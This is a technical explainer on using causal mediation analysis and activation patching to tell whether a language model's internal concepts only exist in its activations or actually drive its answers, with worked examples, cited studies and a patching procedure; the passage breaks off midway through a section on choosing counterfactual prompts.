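# Causal mediation analysis of internal concepts in language models: telling concepts that are merely present from those the answer depends on

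## What is the difference between a concept a model contains and one it computes with?

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect occurs through a chosen intermediate variable. For example, a drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, and a mediation analysis estimates how much of the prevention comes from lowering blood pressure. Since about 2020, researchers have applied the same reasoning to language models, where the cause is the prompt, the effect is the model's answer, and the intermediate variable, or mediator, is an internal representation of some concept.

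The internal state of a language model holds a great deal of information, such as the part of speech of the current word, the language of the passage, and the identity of an animal that the prompt only hints at. Researchers can read much of it with simple tools, but reading alone does not show which information the answer depends on and which could be removed without changing the answer.

### Tokens, layers and directions

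A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position, the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes this vector as holding little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer. The middle layers then add information that the network has computed. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. An activation, written $h$ below, is the vector at one layer and one token position.

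Researchers usually treat a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of activations. The larger $v^\top h$ is for an activation $h$, the more strongly the concept is present. A concept with many possible values, such as part of speech, needs several directions, which together span a subspace. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) train a linear classifier to sort activations into $C$ classes, subtract the average row from its weight matrix, and keep the leading $C-1$ right singular vectors as the concept's subspace. They use a single direction for a concept measured on a scale. This method defines a concept by what an outside observer can extract from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

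One example from the Claude paper is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is 8, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A person would probably work in two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight legs. A model might do the same, with middle layers computing the animal and later layers looking up its number of legs. But "webs", "legs" and "eight" might also have appeared together so often in its training text that it goes from the words to the number directly. "Spider" would then become active without affecting the answer, because text about webs tends to mention spiders soon afterwards. An observer would find spider in the activations in both cases.

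### What a probe measures

The standard tool for finding a concept in a model is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the concept from activations. To build one for spider, a researcher collects activations from prompts that imply a spider and from prompts that imply other animals, fits the weights of $p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ without changing the model, and tests the result on new prompts. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes linear probes as testing what information is present. Researchers also push activations along the directions that probes find, so the same vector may be used both to detect a concept and to change the model's behavior. Evidence that the vector detects the concept is easily mistaken for evidence that it can change the behavior.

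A probe can be accurate by detecting a cue that merely accompanies the concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, gives the example of a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction. If the training examples all ask for the red mug, the probe may track the red mug's height whatever the instruction says. To test for this, one can change the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and check that the readout switches to the bowl's height. A spider probe would need a similar test, using prompts that imply a spider without mentioning webs.

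Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised the more general worry that the probe may have learned the property by itself. If an activation preserves the input without loss, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. To test for this, they used a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

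Two part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, were almost equally accurate but differed widely in selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared. Probes on the first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gave higher accuracy because word identity is easier to read from it.

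Control tasks have become routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and Wang and colleagues define decodability as selectivity. Researchers also design controls to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether transplanting a state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, on a scale where perfect ranking is 0.5 above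 chance.

A weakness of the method is its assumption that only the probe, and never the representation, can supply the answers to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags even though it had ranked as the least able to learn a task by itself in other tests. Activations carry word identity, and a random tag is a function of word identity, so a high control score may not come from the probe's own learning.

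### Separating the model's share from the probe's

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) used mediation analysis to measure how much of a probe's score reflects what the language model learned. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on small programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training text showed each program and the first and last states of the grid, but not the states in between. They then trained a probe to predict the robot's intermediate positions and surroundings from the model's activations. The rules of the grid world affect the probe's score by three paths: through the text that trains the language model, through the labels that train the probe, and through the labels that test it. Only the effect through the first path is evidence of what the language model learned.

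Write $\mathrm{acc}(A, B)$ for the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from a world with rules $A$ and the probe is predicting states under rules $B$. With $M$ for the true rules and $M'$ for altered ones, the model's own contribution is

$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M', M),$$

the accuracy lost if the model had grown up in the wrong world. Measuring it would mean training the language model twice. Jin and Rinard retrain only the probe and compute $\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M')$. Provided that $\mathrm{acc}(M, M') \geq \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$, this cheaper difference cannot exceed the one they want, so a positive result proves that the model contributed something. (They also require that $\mathrm{acc}(M', M') \geq \mathrm{acc}(M, M)$, which gives the same guarantee with the two worlds exchanged.) For $M'$ they permuted the commands, so that "turn right" turned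 the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right.

The model's share was always positive but often small. For program steps that the training text had shown as final states, a probe with two hidden layers scored about 51%, and about 15 points of that remained after the comparison. For steps that the text had never shown, the same kind of probe scored about 58%, but only about 7 points remained, so ranking the two by raw accuracy reverses their order by the model's share.

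The approach needs a believable alternative world, and many concepts don't have one. For example, nobody can say what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. A poorly chosen alternative also fails without any obvious sign. When Jin and Rinard exchanged left and right turns, the new labels were so similar to the originals that the difference was close to zero. The causal chain runs from training data through the model to a probe's score. It can establish that the model learned to represent the robot's position, but it doesn't include the model's output.

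### From "is it encoded?" to "is it used?"

An activation can contain information that no later part of the model uses. One reason is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever an earlier layer wrote stays there unless a later one cancels it. Another is that a model that must predict every kind of text computes many features that the current prompt does not need. For example, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), nesting depth was decodable, but deleting it had almost no effect on behaviour. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), large shifts along a fitted count direction left the answer unchanged.

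Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property from a model's activations, which should hurt performance if the model uses that property. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in missing words. To delete a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the activations, then used a projection to remove the information the classifier used. They repeated this with new linear classifiers until none could beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common label by more than a point. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

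Any damage to an activation may hurt prediction, so they also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the true labels back and retrained the final layer to test whether the missing property alone explained the drop in accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
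|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The probe identified phrase boundaries with about 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing the most common label, yet removing the phrase-boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage done by removal, though six data points are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation. The phrase-boundary result also depends on the input, which in these runs included the word BERT was predicting. When the experimenters masked that word,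 as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than the random control did.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the work for dependencies and the two kinds of part of speech in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and found smaller effects. The original procedure deleted up to 779 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions, and in two of the three cases random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion. They then tried two gentler methods that remove about one direction per class. With these methods, random deletion barely affected word prediction, while deleting dependencies lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 79.49% or 86.82%, depending on the method. So BERT does use the three properties, but much less than the earlier fall to 7% suggested. They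 lacked the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test, but the original procedure seems unlikely to have hidden a large dependence there, because it tends to do too much damage.

If deleting a concept leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may be ignoring the concept, or the deletion may be incomplete. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, point out that when Elazar and colleagues deleted a property in BERT's early layers, later layers often recovered it, probably from traces that no linear classifier could detect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows the problem more plainly in modern models. Removing the estimated subspace for language identity widely reduced the original probe's accuracy, but a newly trained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

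### Four claims of rising strength

Statements that a model "has" or "represents" a concept can mean at least four things, each demanding more evidence than the one before. For the spider prompt they come to this:

1. Spider is readable. A probe with suitable controls recovers it from the activations above chance, which makes it a present concept.
2. Spider can change the output. If a researcher adds to the spider direction or deletes it, the score of "8" moves.
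3. Spider carries the prompt's effect. When "the animal that spins webs" gives way to "the animal that makes honey", the answer should change from 8 to 6, and a measurable share of that change passes through the component of the activation that represents the animal.
4. Spider carries the effect with the right content. Putting ant in its place yields 6, the number that belongs to ants, as it did in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and does not merely make "8" less likely.

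A concept that can be read from a model's activations may not influence the model's answer, because something else may cause both the activation and the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Suppose an activation accurately predicts refusal. An earlier layer may encode another concept that causes both the activation and the refusal, so the researcher can claim only that refusal is decodable at the activation's layer. Replacing the activation and observing a change in the refusal rate would support a claim about that intervention under the tested conditions, but it would not show that the researcher had found *the* refusal mechanism.

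A concept can influence the answer without carrying the prompt's effect, because a push can move the activation somewhere no ordinary prompt would. Later layers may respond strongly when the spider concept is artificially made much stronger, yet on the real prompt compute the number of legs directly from the words. Mediation analysis measures the effect of the change that the prompt itself produces in the concept. A concept is a central intermediate if the model computes it from the prompt and a large part of the prompt's effect on the answer passes through it.

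A component can carry the prompt's effect and still be mislabelled. The component labelled "spider" might represent "has eight legs", or a mix of the animal and the answer. Davies and colleagues moved towards testing this by altering activations until a probe decoded a chosen new value, whereas amnesic probing only deletes the old one. Setting a new value allows a definite prediction of the new answer.

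In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose, as a principle of research, distinguishing represented information from computationally implicated information. Represented information is everything an observer could decode from a state, and computationally implicated information is what downstream computations actually use. They note that neuroscientists found the same difference in people. The category of a seen object can be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. The usual test, they say, is to selectively remove or change the information and see whether later computation changes as expected.

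Hu and colleagues' other principle separates causal relevance from causal role, since the same intervention effect may fit several accounts of what a component does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. To establish a role, Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation in advance and derive what should change, where, and what should stay the same. If the concept "spider" feeds a lookup of leg counts, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to 6 without changing the answer's language, and the replacement should have no effect at layers where the model has already computed the number.

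## How is the share of an answer that passes through a concept defined?

Replacing the spider prompt with the honeybee prompt changes the answer from 8 to 6. The share of that change that passes through the concept of the animal needs a careful definition because a network is nonlinear, so the effect of changing the concept can depend on what the rest of the network is computing. Epidemiologists and computer scientists developed the definitions between 1992 and 2001 for problems such as the side effects of drugs, and these definitions apply to language models with little change.

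### Two ordinary runs and two mixed ones

Let $X$ be the prompt, $M$ the mediator and $Y$ the output. The causal graph has three arrows:

$$X \longrightarrow M \longrightarrow Y, \qquad X \longrightarrow Y.$$

The direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$ covers every route from the prompt to the output that avoids the mediator $M$. In the spider example, $M$ is the part of an activation that represents the animal, and the direct arrow includes any learned association of the words "webs" and "legs" with the number 8.

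The spider prompt is $x$, and the honeybee prompt is $x'$. The honeybee prompt is the counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in the feature under study and has a different answer. $M(x)$ is the mediator's value when the model runs on $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is the output when the model runs on $x$ with the mediator set to $m$. Setting the mediator to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing, so the ordinary output on the spider prompt is $Y(x, M(x))$. The definitions also need mixed quantities such as $Y(x, M(x'))$, the output on the spider prompt with the mediator set to its value from the honeybee prompt.

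The output has to be a single number. A common choice is the logit difference, the model's unnormalised score for one answer minus its score for a rival, here "8" minus "6". A logit difference of 4 makes "8" about 55 times as probable as "6" (since $e^4 \approx 55$), and a difference of −4 reverses the odds. Suppose that an experiment gave these invented results:

| | Mediator from the spider prompt, $M(x)$ | Mediator from the honeybee prompt, $M(x')$ |
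|---|---|---|
| Model reads the spider prompt, $x$ | 4 | −2 |
| Model reads the honeybee prompt, $x'$ | 1 | −4 |

The 4 and the −4 come from ordinary runs. In the other two runs, the mediator doesn't match the prompt. Both times the model favors the answer that matches the mediator, but by a smaller margin than in the ordinary runs.

All the standard effects are differences between entries in this table:

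| Effect | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$ | $-4 - 4 = -8$ |
| Natural direct effect | $Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$ | $1 - 4 = -3$ |
| Pure indirect effect | $Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$ | $-2 - 4 = -6$ |
| Total indirect effect | $Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x', M(x))$ | $-4 - 1 = -5$ |
| Controlled direct effect at $m$ | $Y(x', m) - Y(x, m)$ | $-3$ at $m = M(x)$; $-2$ at $m = M(x')$ |

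The total effect is the change in the output when one prompt replaces the other. The natural direct effect is the change in the output when the prompt changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The pure indirect effect is the change in the output when only the mediator changes. The total indirect effect is what the mediator's change adds once the prompt has already changed. A controlled direct effect compares the two prompts with the mediator fixed at any value the experimenter chooses, such as the value for an ant or a crab.

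### Where the definitions came from

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, sought to separate an exposure's direct effect on disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. They defined the "pure direct effect" as the effect the exposure would have if it could not influence the intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, kept this definition but renamed the effect the "natural direct effect", as Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*.

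Indirect effects had been harder to define. Holding the mediator constant isolates the direct effect, but there is no variable one can hold constant to remove the direct effect and leave only the indirect one. Pearl noted that the indirect effect had therefore seemed to lack any operational meaning. He solved this by withholding the treatment and giving each patient the mediator value that the treatment would have produced.

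In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients who receive it take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. Consider a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because aspirin intake is held at the patient's untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is a full recovery. A doctor considering prescribing aspirin with the drug needs the controlled effect. A manufacturer hoping to remove the headaches needs the natural effect, because patients without headaches would return to their usual aspirin intake.

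Natural effects are usually the relevant ones for a language model, because the aim is to explain a change that the prompt produces. Controlled effects are useful for checking whether the direct route behaves the same way whatever the animal is.

### Why the parts add up, and when they don't

The total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect. To prove it, add and subtract $Y(x', M(x))$:

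$$
\begin{aligned}
Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)) &= \underbrace{\bigl[Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))\bigr]}_{\text{natural direct}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{\bigl[Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x', M(x))\bigr]}_{\text{total indirect}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the example, $-8 = -3 + (-5)$. The proof uses no property of the network, so the identity holds however nonlinear the model is.

The two ordinary runs are at opposite corners of the table of results. We can go from the first to the second by changing the prompt and then the mediator, as in the identity, or by changing the mediator first. The second order splits the total effect into the pure indirect effect and a remainder called the total direct effect, $Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x'))$. Here, $-8 = -6 + (-2)$. The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both first steps from the same corner, so they don't necessarily add up to the total effect. In this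 example they add up to −9, not −8.

The discrepancy is the interaction between prompt and mediator:

$$I = Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x, M(x)).$$

In the example, $I = -4 - 1 + 2 + 4 = 1$. Changing both the prompt and the animal lowers the logit difference by one unit less than the sum of the two separate changes. The total indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus $I$, and the total direct effect is the natural direct effect plus $I$, so one decomposition assigns the interaction to the indirect path and the other to the direct path. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the two decompositions agree when there is no interaction on the additive scale and generally differ otherwise.

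The interaction can account for the whole effect. If Pearl's patient recovers when given both the drug and aspirin, but neither has any effect alone, then both pure effects are zero and the total indirect effect is 100% of the total effect.

The share mediated is an indirect effect divided by the total effect, so it also depends on which indirect effect is used. In the spider example it is $6/8 = 75\%$ with the pure indirect effect and $5/8 = 62.5\%$ with the total indirect effect. The first measures how much of the change would occur if only the animal changed, and the second measures how much of it would disappear if the animal stayed the same, so neither is the one true share. The choice hardly matters when the two are close, as here, but when they are far apart there is an interaction that a single percentage doesn't show, and it is probably more interesting than either number.

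The word "share" can also mislead, because effects along different paths may have opposite signs. A standard example, which Pearl takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the indirect effect is protective while the direct effect is harmful. If the direct effect were $+3$ and the total indirect effect $-2$, the total effect would be $+1$ and the share mediated $-200\%$. In such cases, reporting the effects themselves is better than reporting a share.

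The share also depends on how it is averaged over prompt pairs. Suppose one pair has a total effect of −8 and a pure indirect effect of −6, and another has −1 and −0.1. Their shares are 75% and 10%, which average 42.5%, but the sum of the indirect effects divided by the sum of the total effects is about 68%. Dividing the sums gives little weight to pairs where changing the prompt barely changed the answer, and it is less likely to produce extreme values from dividing by a number close to zero.

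### The share depends on the scale of the output

Interaction depends on the measurement scale as well as on the model. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models and measured gender bias as the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The paper defined each effect as a proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$.

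A logit difference is the logarithm of such a ratio. If effects add on the logit scale, they multiply on the ratio scale, and proportional changes then satisfy

$$1 + \text{TE} = (1 + \text{NDE})(1 + \text{PIE}),$$

where TE is the total effect, NDE the natural direct effect and PIE the pure indirect effect. Suppose that a mediator carried exactly half of the nurse example's change in logit difference, with no interaction. On the logit scale, both definitions would give a share of 50%. On the ratio scale, the pure indirect effect would be $\sqrt{93.6} - 1 \approx 8.7$, only 9% of the total, and the total indirect effect would be 91% of it. The runs are identical in both cases, and only the arithmetic applied to the output has changed.

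Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model. It is less surprising where the effects are small, because the product of two small numbers is even smaller. On one set of pronoun sentences, the smallest standard GPT-2 model had a total effect of 0.25, compared with 112 on the sentences about professions. An advantage of using the logit difference is that the network's last step, which turns scores into probabilities, adds no interaction, though earlier layers still can.

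### Each direction of patching gives a different indirect effect

Researchers obtain the mixed quantities by activation patching, running the model on one prompt while replacing chosen activations with those from another run. They can patch in either direction between the two runs.

Patching the counterfactual value into the original run gives $Y(x, M(x'))$. In the example, this lowers the logit difference on the spider prompt from 4 to −2, so the pure indirect effect is −2 − 4 = −6. Restoring the original value in the counterfactual run gives $Y(x', M(x))$. This raises the logit difference on the honeybee prompt from −4 to 1. The total indirect effect is the unpatched result minus the patched one, or −4 − 1 = −5.

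The interpretability literature usually calls the original prompt "clean" and the counterfactual "corrupted". Noising means putting corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising means the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that denoising identifies activations sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising identifies activations necessary to maintain it. The spider value in the example is both necessary and sufficient, because the model stops preferring "8" without it and prefers "8" again on the honeybee prompt when it is restored. The two tests can disagree, most obviously when a second route can produce the answer by itself. Noising may then have almost no effect while denoising restores the answer completely.

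One of Pearl's theorems implies that the total indirect effect of changing $x$ to $x'$ equals minus the pure indirect effect of changing $x'$ to $x$. For a change from the honeybee prompt to the spider prompt, the pure indirect effect is $1 - (-4) = 5$. Which effect is called "pure" and which "total" therefore depends on which prompt the analyst treats as the starting point, and papers differ in which they choose.

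Papers also differ in their terms, baselines and signs. Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, expressed as a proportion. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, uses the same name for the total indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) takes the corrupted prompt as its baseline, so denoising gives the pure indirect effect relative to that baseline. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, subtract the patched output from the original, which would turn an effect of −6 into +6.

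The most confusing term is "total effect", because papers use it for different quantities. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses it for the effect of altering an internal component and letting the consequences spread through the network. If the alteration replaces $M(x)$ with $M(x')$, that quantity is the pure indirect effect of the prompt, which is −6 in the example, whereas the total effect of the prompt is −8. To compare results from two papers, a reader has to check which prompt the model was reading, where the inserted value came from, and which output the researchers subtracted from which.

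### Why these quantities are hard to estimate in people

In medicine, nobody can observe the mixed quantities directly, because a patient who takes the drug has the mediator value it produces, and a patient who doesn't has the value that occurs without it. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which every patient spends time both on and off the treatment, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Researchers running such a trial observe $Y(x, M(x))$ and $Y(x', M(x'))$ for each person, but not $Y(x', M(x))$ for anyone whose mediator responds to the treatment.

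Researchers get round this with a formula that combines averages from different groups of people. With $C$ for background characteristics such as age,

$$
\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(x', M(x))\bigr] = \sum_{c}\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x', m, c]\; P(m \mid x, c)\; P(c).
$$

The first factor comes from treated people with each mediator value, and the second from the frequency of that value among untreated people. Nabi and Benkeser list a sufficient set of assumptions:

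1. Consistency: a person who actually has a given treatment and mediator value has the outcome that the notation assigns to that combination.
2. Positivity: every relevant combination of treatment and mediator has some chance of occurring among people with each set of background characteristics.
3. No unmeasured confounding: once the analysis accounts for $C$, no hidden factor links treatment to the mediator or the outcome, or links the mediator to the outcome.
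4. Cross-world independence: among people with the same $C$, the mediator value a person would have under one treatment is independent of the outcome the person would have under the other treatment at any fixed mediator value.

The third is hard to satisfy in observational studies, where, for example, people who take aspirin may be sicker than those who don't. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the no-confounding conditions are very strong but hold in an experiment that randomises both treatment and mediator. The fourth may fail even in such an experiment.

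To see why, suppose that half of all patients would take aspirin if untreated. Suppose also that, among patients on the drug, half recover only if they take aspirin and half only if they avoid it. A trial that randomly assigned both the drug and aspirin would find that 50% of treated patients recover, with or without aspirin. Now suppose everyone received the drug but took aspirin only if they would have taken it untreated. Everyone would recover if the aspirin takers were the patients it helps, and nobody would if they were the patients it harms. The trial data are the same in both cases, so the formula gives 50% for each.

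A researcher could measure the drug's natural direct effect by recording each patient's aspirin use without the drug, then giving the drug and holding aspirin at the recorded level. But this requires testing the same people twice under strict control, which Pearl considers rarely feasible. Robins and Richardson give a case where an analyst who assumes cross-world independence gets the natural direct effect wrong, and no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could reveal the mistake. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes the assumption as hard to verify with data or justify from background knowledge.

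Some statisticians avoid it by estimating a different quantity, called an interventional effect. Each person gets a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution under the other treatment, instead of that person's own value. Nabi and Benkeser point out that this needs only the first three assumptions but answers a different question. In the aspirin example, the interventional effect would correctly predict that half of the treated patients recover if doctors hand out aspirin by coin toss, but it would not describe what happens when patients follow their own habits.

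### What changes when the subject is a network

Most of these difficulties do not arise with a language model. A researcher can run it on the honeybee prompt, store $M(x')$, then run the same model on the spider prompt with the stored value in place. The first run does not affect the second, whereas a drug might have lasting effects on a patient. Vig and colleagues likewise say that their method avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same unit under two different treatments.

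Researchers can therefore compute all four entries in the table of results for a single pair of prompts, without averaging. They do not have to adjust for hidden differences between groups, because there are no groups. They also do not have to assume cross-world independence, because they can compute both $M(x')$ and $Y(x, m)$ by running the same network on known inputs. Positivity is not needed to obtain a number, although a mixed state that no ordinary prompt produces may still be a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. The statistical assumptions are needed again when researchers estimate mediation by regression on observed quantities, without setting the mediator themselves.

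In every case, the researcher assumes that the vector being changed represents the concept and nothing else. The calculated effect is exact for the numbers that were replaced, but whether those numbers represent "the animal" is a separate claim. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, a refusal might depend on a concept of toxicity or merely on the mention of a particular demographic group. Replacing a vector that contains both would change the refusal either way, so the change wouldn't show which one the refusal depends on.

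In an extreme case, the mediator is the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position. The later layers of a standard transformer compute everything from it, so patching it in from the honeybee run reproduces the honeybee output exactly. Then $Y(x, M(x')) = Y(x', M(x'))$, and the share mediated is 100% by either definition. It would be 100% for any pair of prompts with different answers, so it doesn't show whether the model identified the animal.

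Smaller mediators have the same problem to a lesser degree. Dobriban writes the model's output as $g(e, e^{\perp})$, where $e$ is the mediator and $e^{\perp}$ is everything else that feeds the output. To fit the definitions above, $e^{\perp}$ must exclude components that depend on $e$, because later layers must be able to change with the new animal. More importantly, the experimenter chooses what to include in $e$ and what to leave in $e^{\perp}$. Suppose the vector behind the invented −6 contained both the animal and a leg count the model had already begun to compute. If replacing only the animal part lowered the logit difference from 4 to just 3, the animal's share would be 12.5%, not 75%.

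The share can also come out too low if the model represents the animal in several directions or at several token positions and the experimenter replaces only one of them. The influence of the rest then counts as part of the direct effect, which lowers the share when the rest push the answer the same way as the replaced part. The prompts also matter, because "spins webs" and "makes honey" differ in their verbs and objects as well as in the animal they imply, and a vector computed from the difference between the two runs may contain all of these differences.

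## How is an indirect effect measured inside a language model?

To run a model on the spider prompt with the honeybee prompt's mediator, a researcher has to choose something to overwrite, and a transformer offers many candidates. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

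$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention block and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. The mediators that Mueller and colleagues survey range from a layer's full output vector down to single heads and single neurons, a neuron being one number in a vector.

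### The patching procedure

For the two animal prompts, a patching experiment goes as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the feature under study, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and the same sentence with "makes honey". Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.
2. Check that the model answers both prompts correctly, and drop the pairs where it doesn't.
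3. Run the model on each prompt, store the activations and record the outputs.
4. Choose a layer, a token position and a component.
5. Run the model on one prompt again, overwriting the chosen activation with the stored one from the other prompt. Everything downstream then computes as usual.
6. Record the output of the patched run.
7. Average the effect over all pairs, then repeat for the other layers, positions and components of interest.
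8. Report an interval for the average.
9. Patch randomly chosen components of the same kind and number, and compare their effects with the main result.

The second step is needed because the model may get many of the prompts wrong. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, and GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in many early experiments, had an accuracy of only 49.0% on them. For the fourth step, *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components once the rough location is known. The fifth step also needs a check on the code. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words they have been told to avoid, the researchers confirmed that running the patching code without replacing anything gave exactly the same probability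 as an ordinary run.

Researchers often rescale the result so that they can compare prompt pairs. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, uses

$$R = \frac{M_p - M_c}{M_o - M_c},$$

where $M_o$, $M_c$ and $M_p$ are the model's preference for the original answer in the original, counterfactual and patched runs. In the invented spider example, restoring the spider activation in the honeybee run gives $R = 5/8$, the same share as the total indirect effect. $R$ can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the wrong way. The chart study leaves such values as they are, which is better than cutting them off at 0 and 1, because they may reveal components that work against each other.

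*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) resamples the source prompts 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for the effect. The interval shows how much the result depends on which prompts were sampled, but not whether it would hold for prompts with different wording.

A control patch that barely changes the activations makes for a weak comparison. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examines how a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, changes a model's computation. The study replaced the activations in the five layers that the system prompt had changed most with those from a run without it, then did the same for the five layers it had changed least. A model passed if the first patch altered the proportion of code in its answers by over 0.01 more than the second did. But replacing an activation with a similar one is unlikely to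 do much, so the least-changed layers were a weak control. The sample was also small, at ten coding queries per model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, recommends control patches of unrelated states. These are most convincing when they change the activations about as much as the main patch does.

### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

Patching can only detect the effects of activations that differ between the two runs. To answer the spider prompt, the model has to identify the question as being about legs, but the honeybee prompt is about legs too. The components that identify the topic therefore seem to have no effect, however much the answer depends on them.

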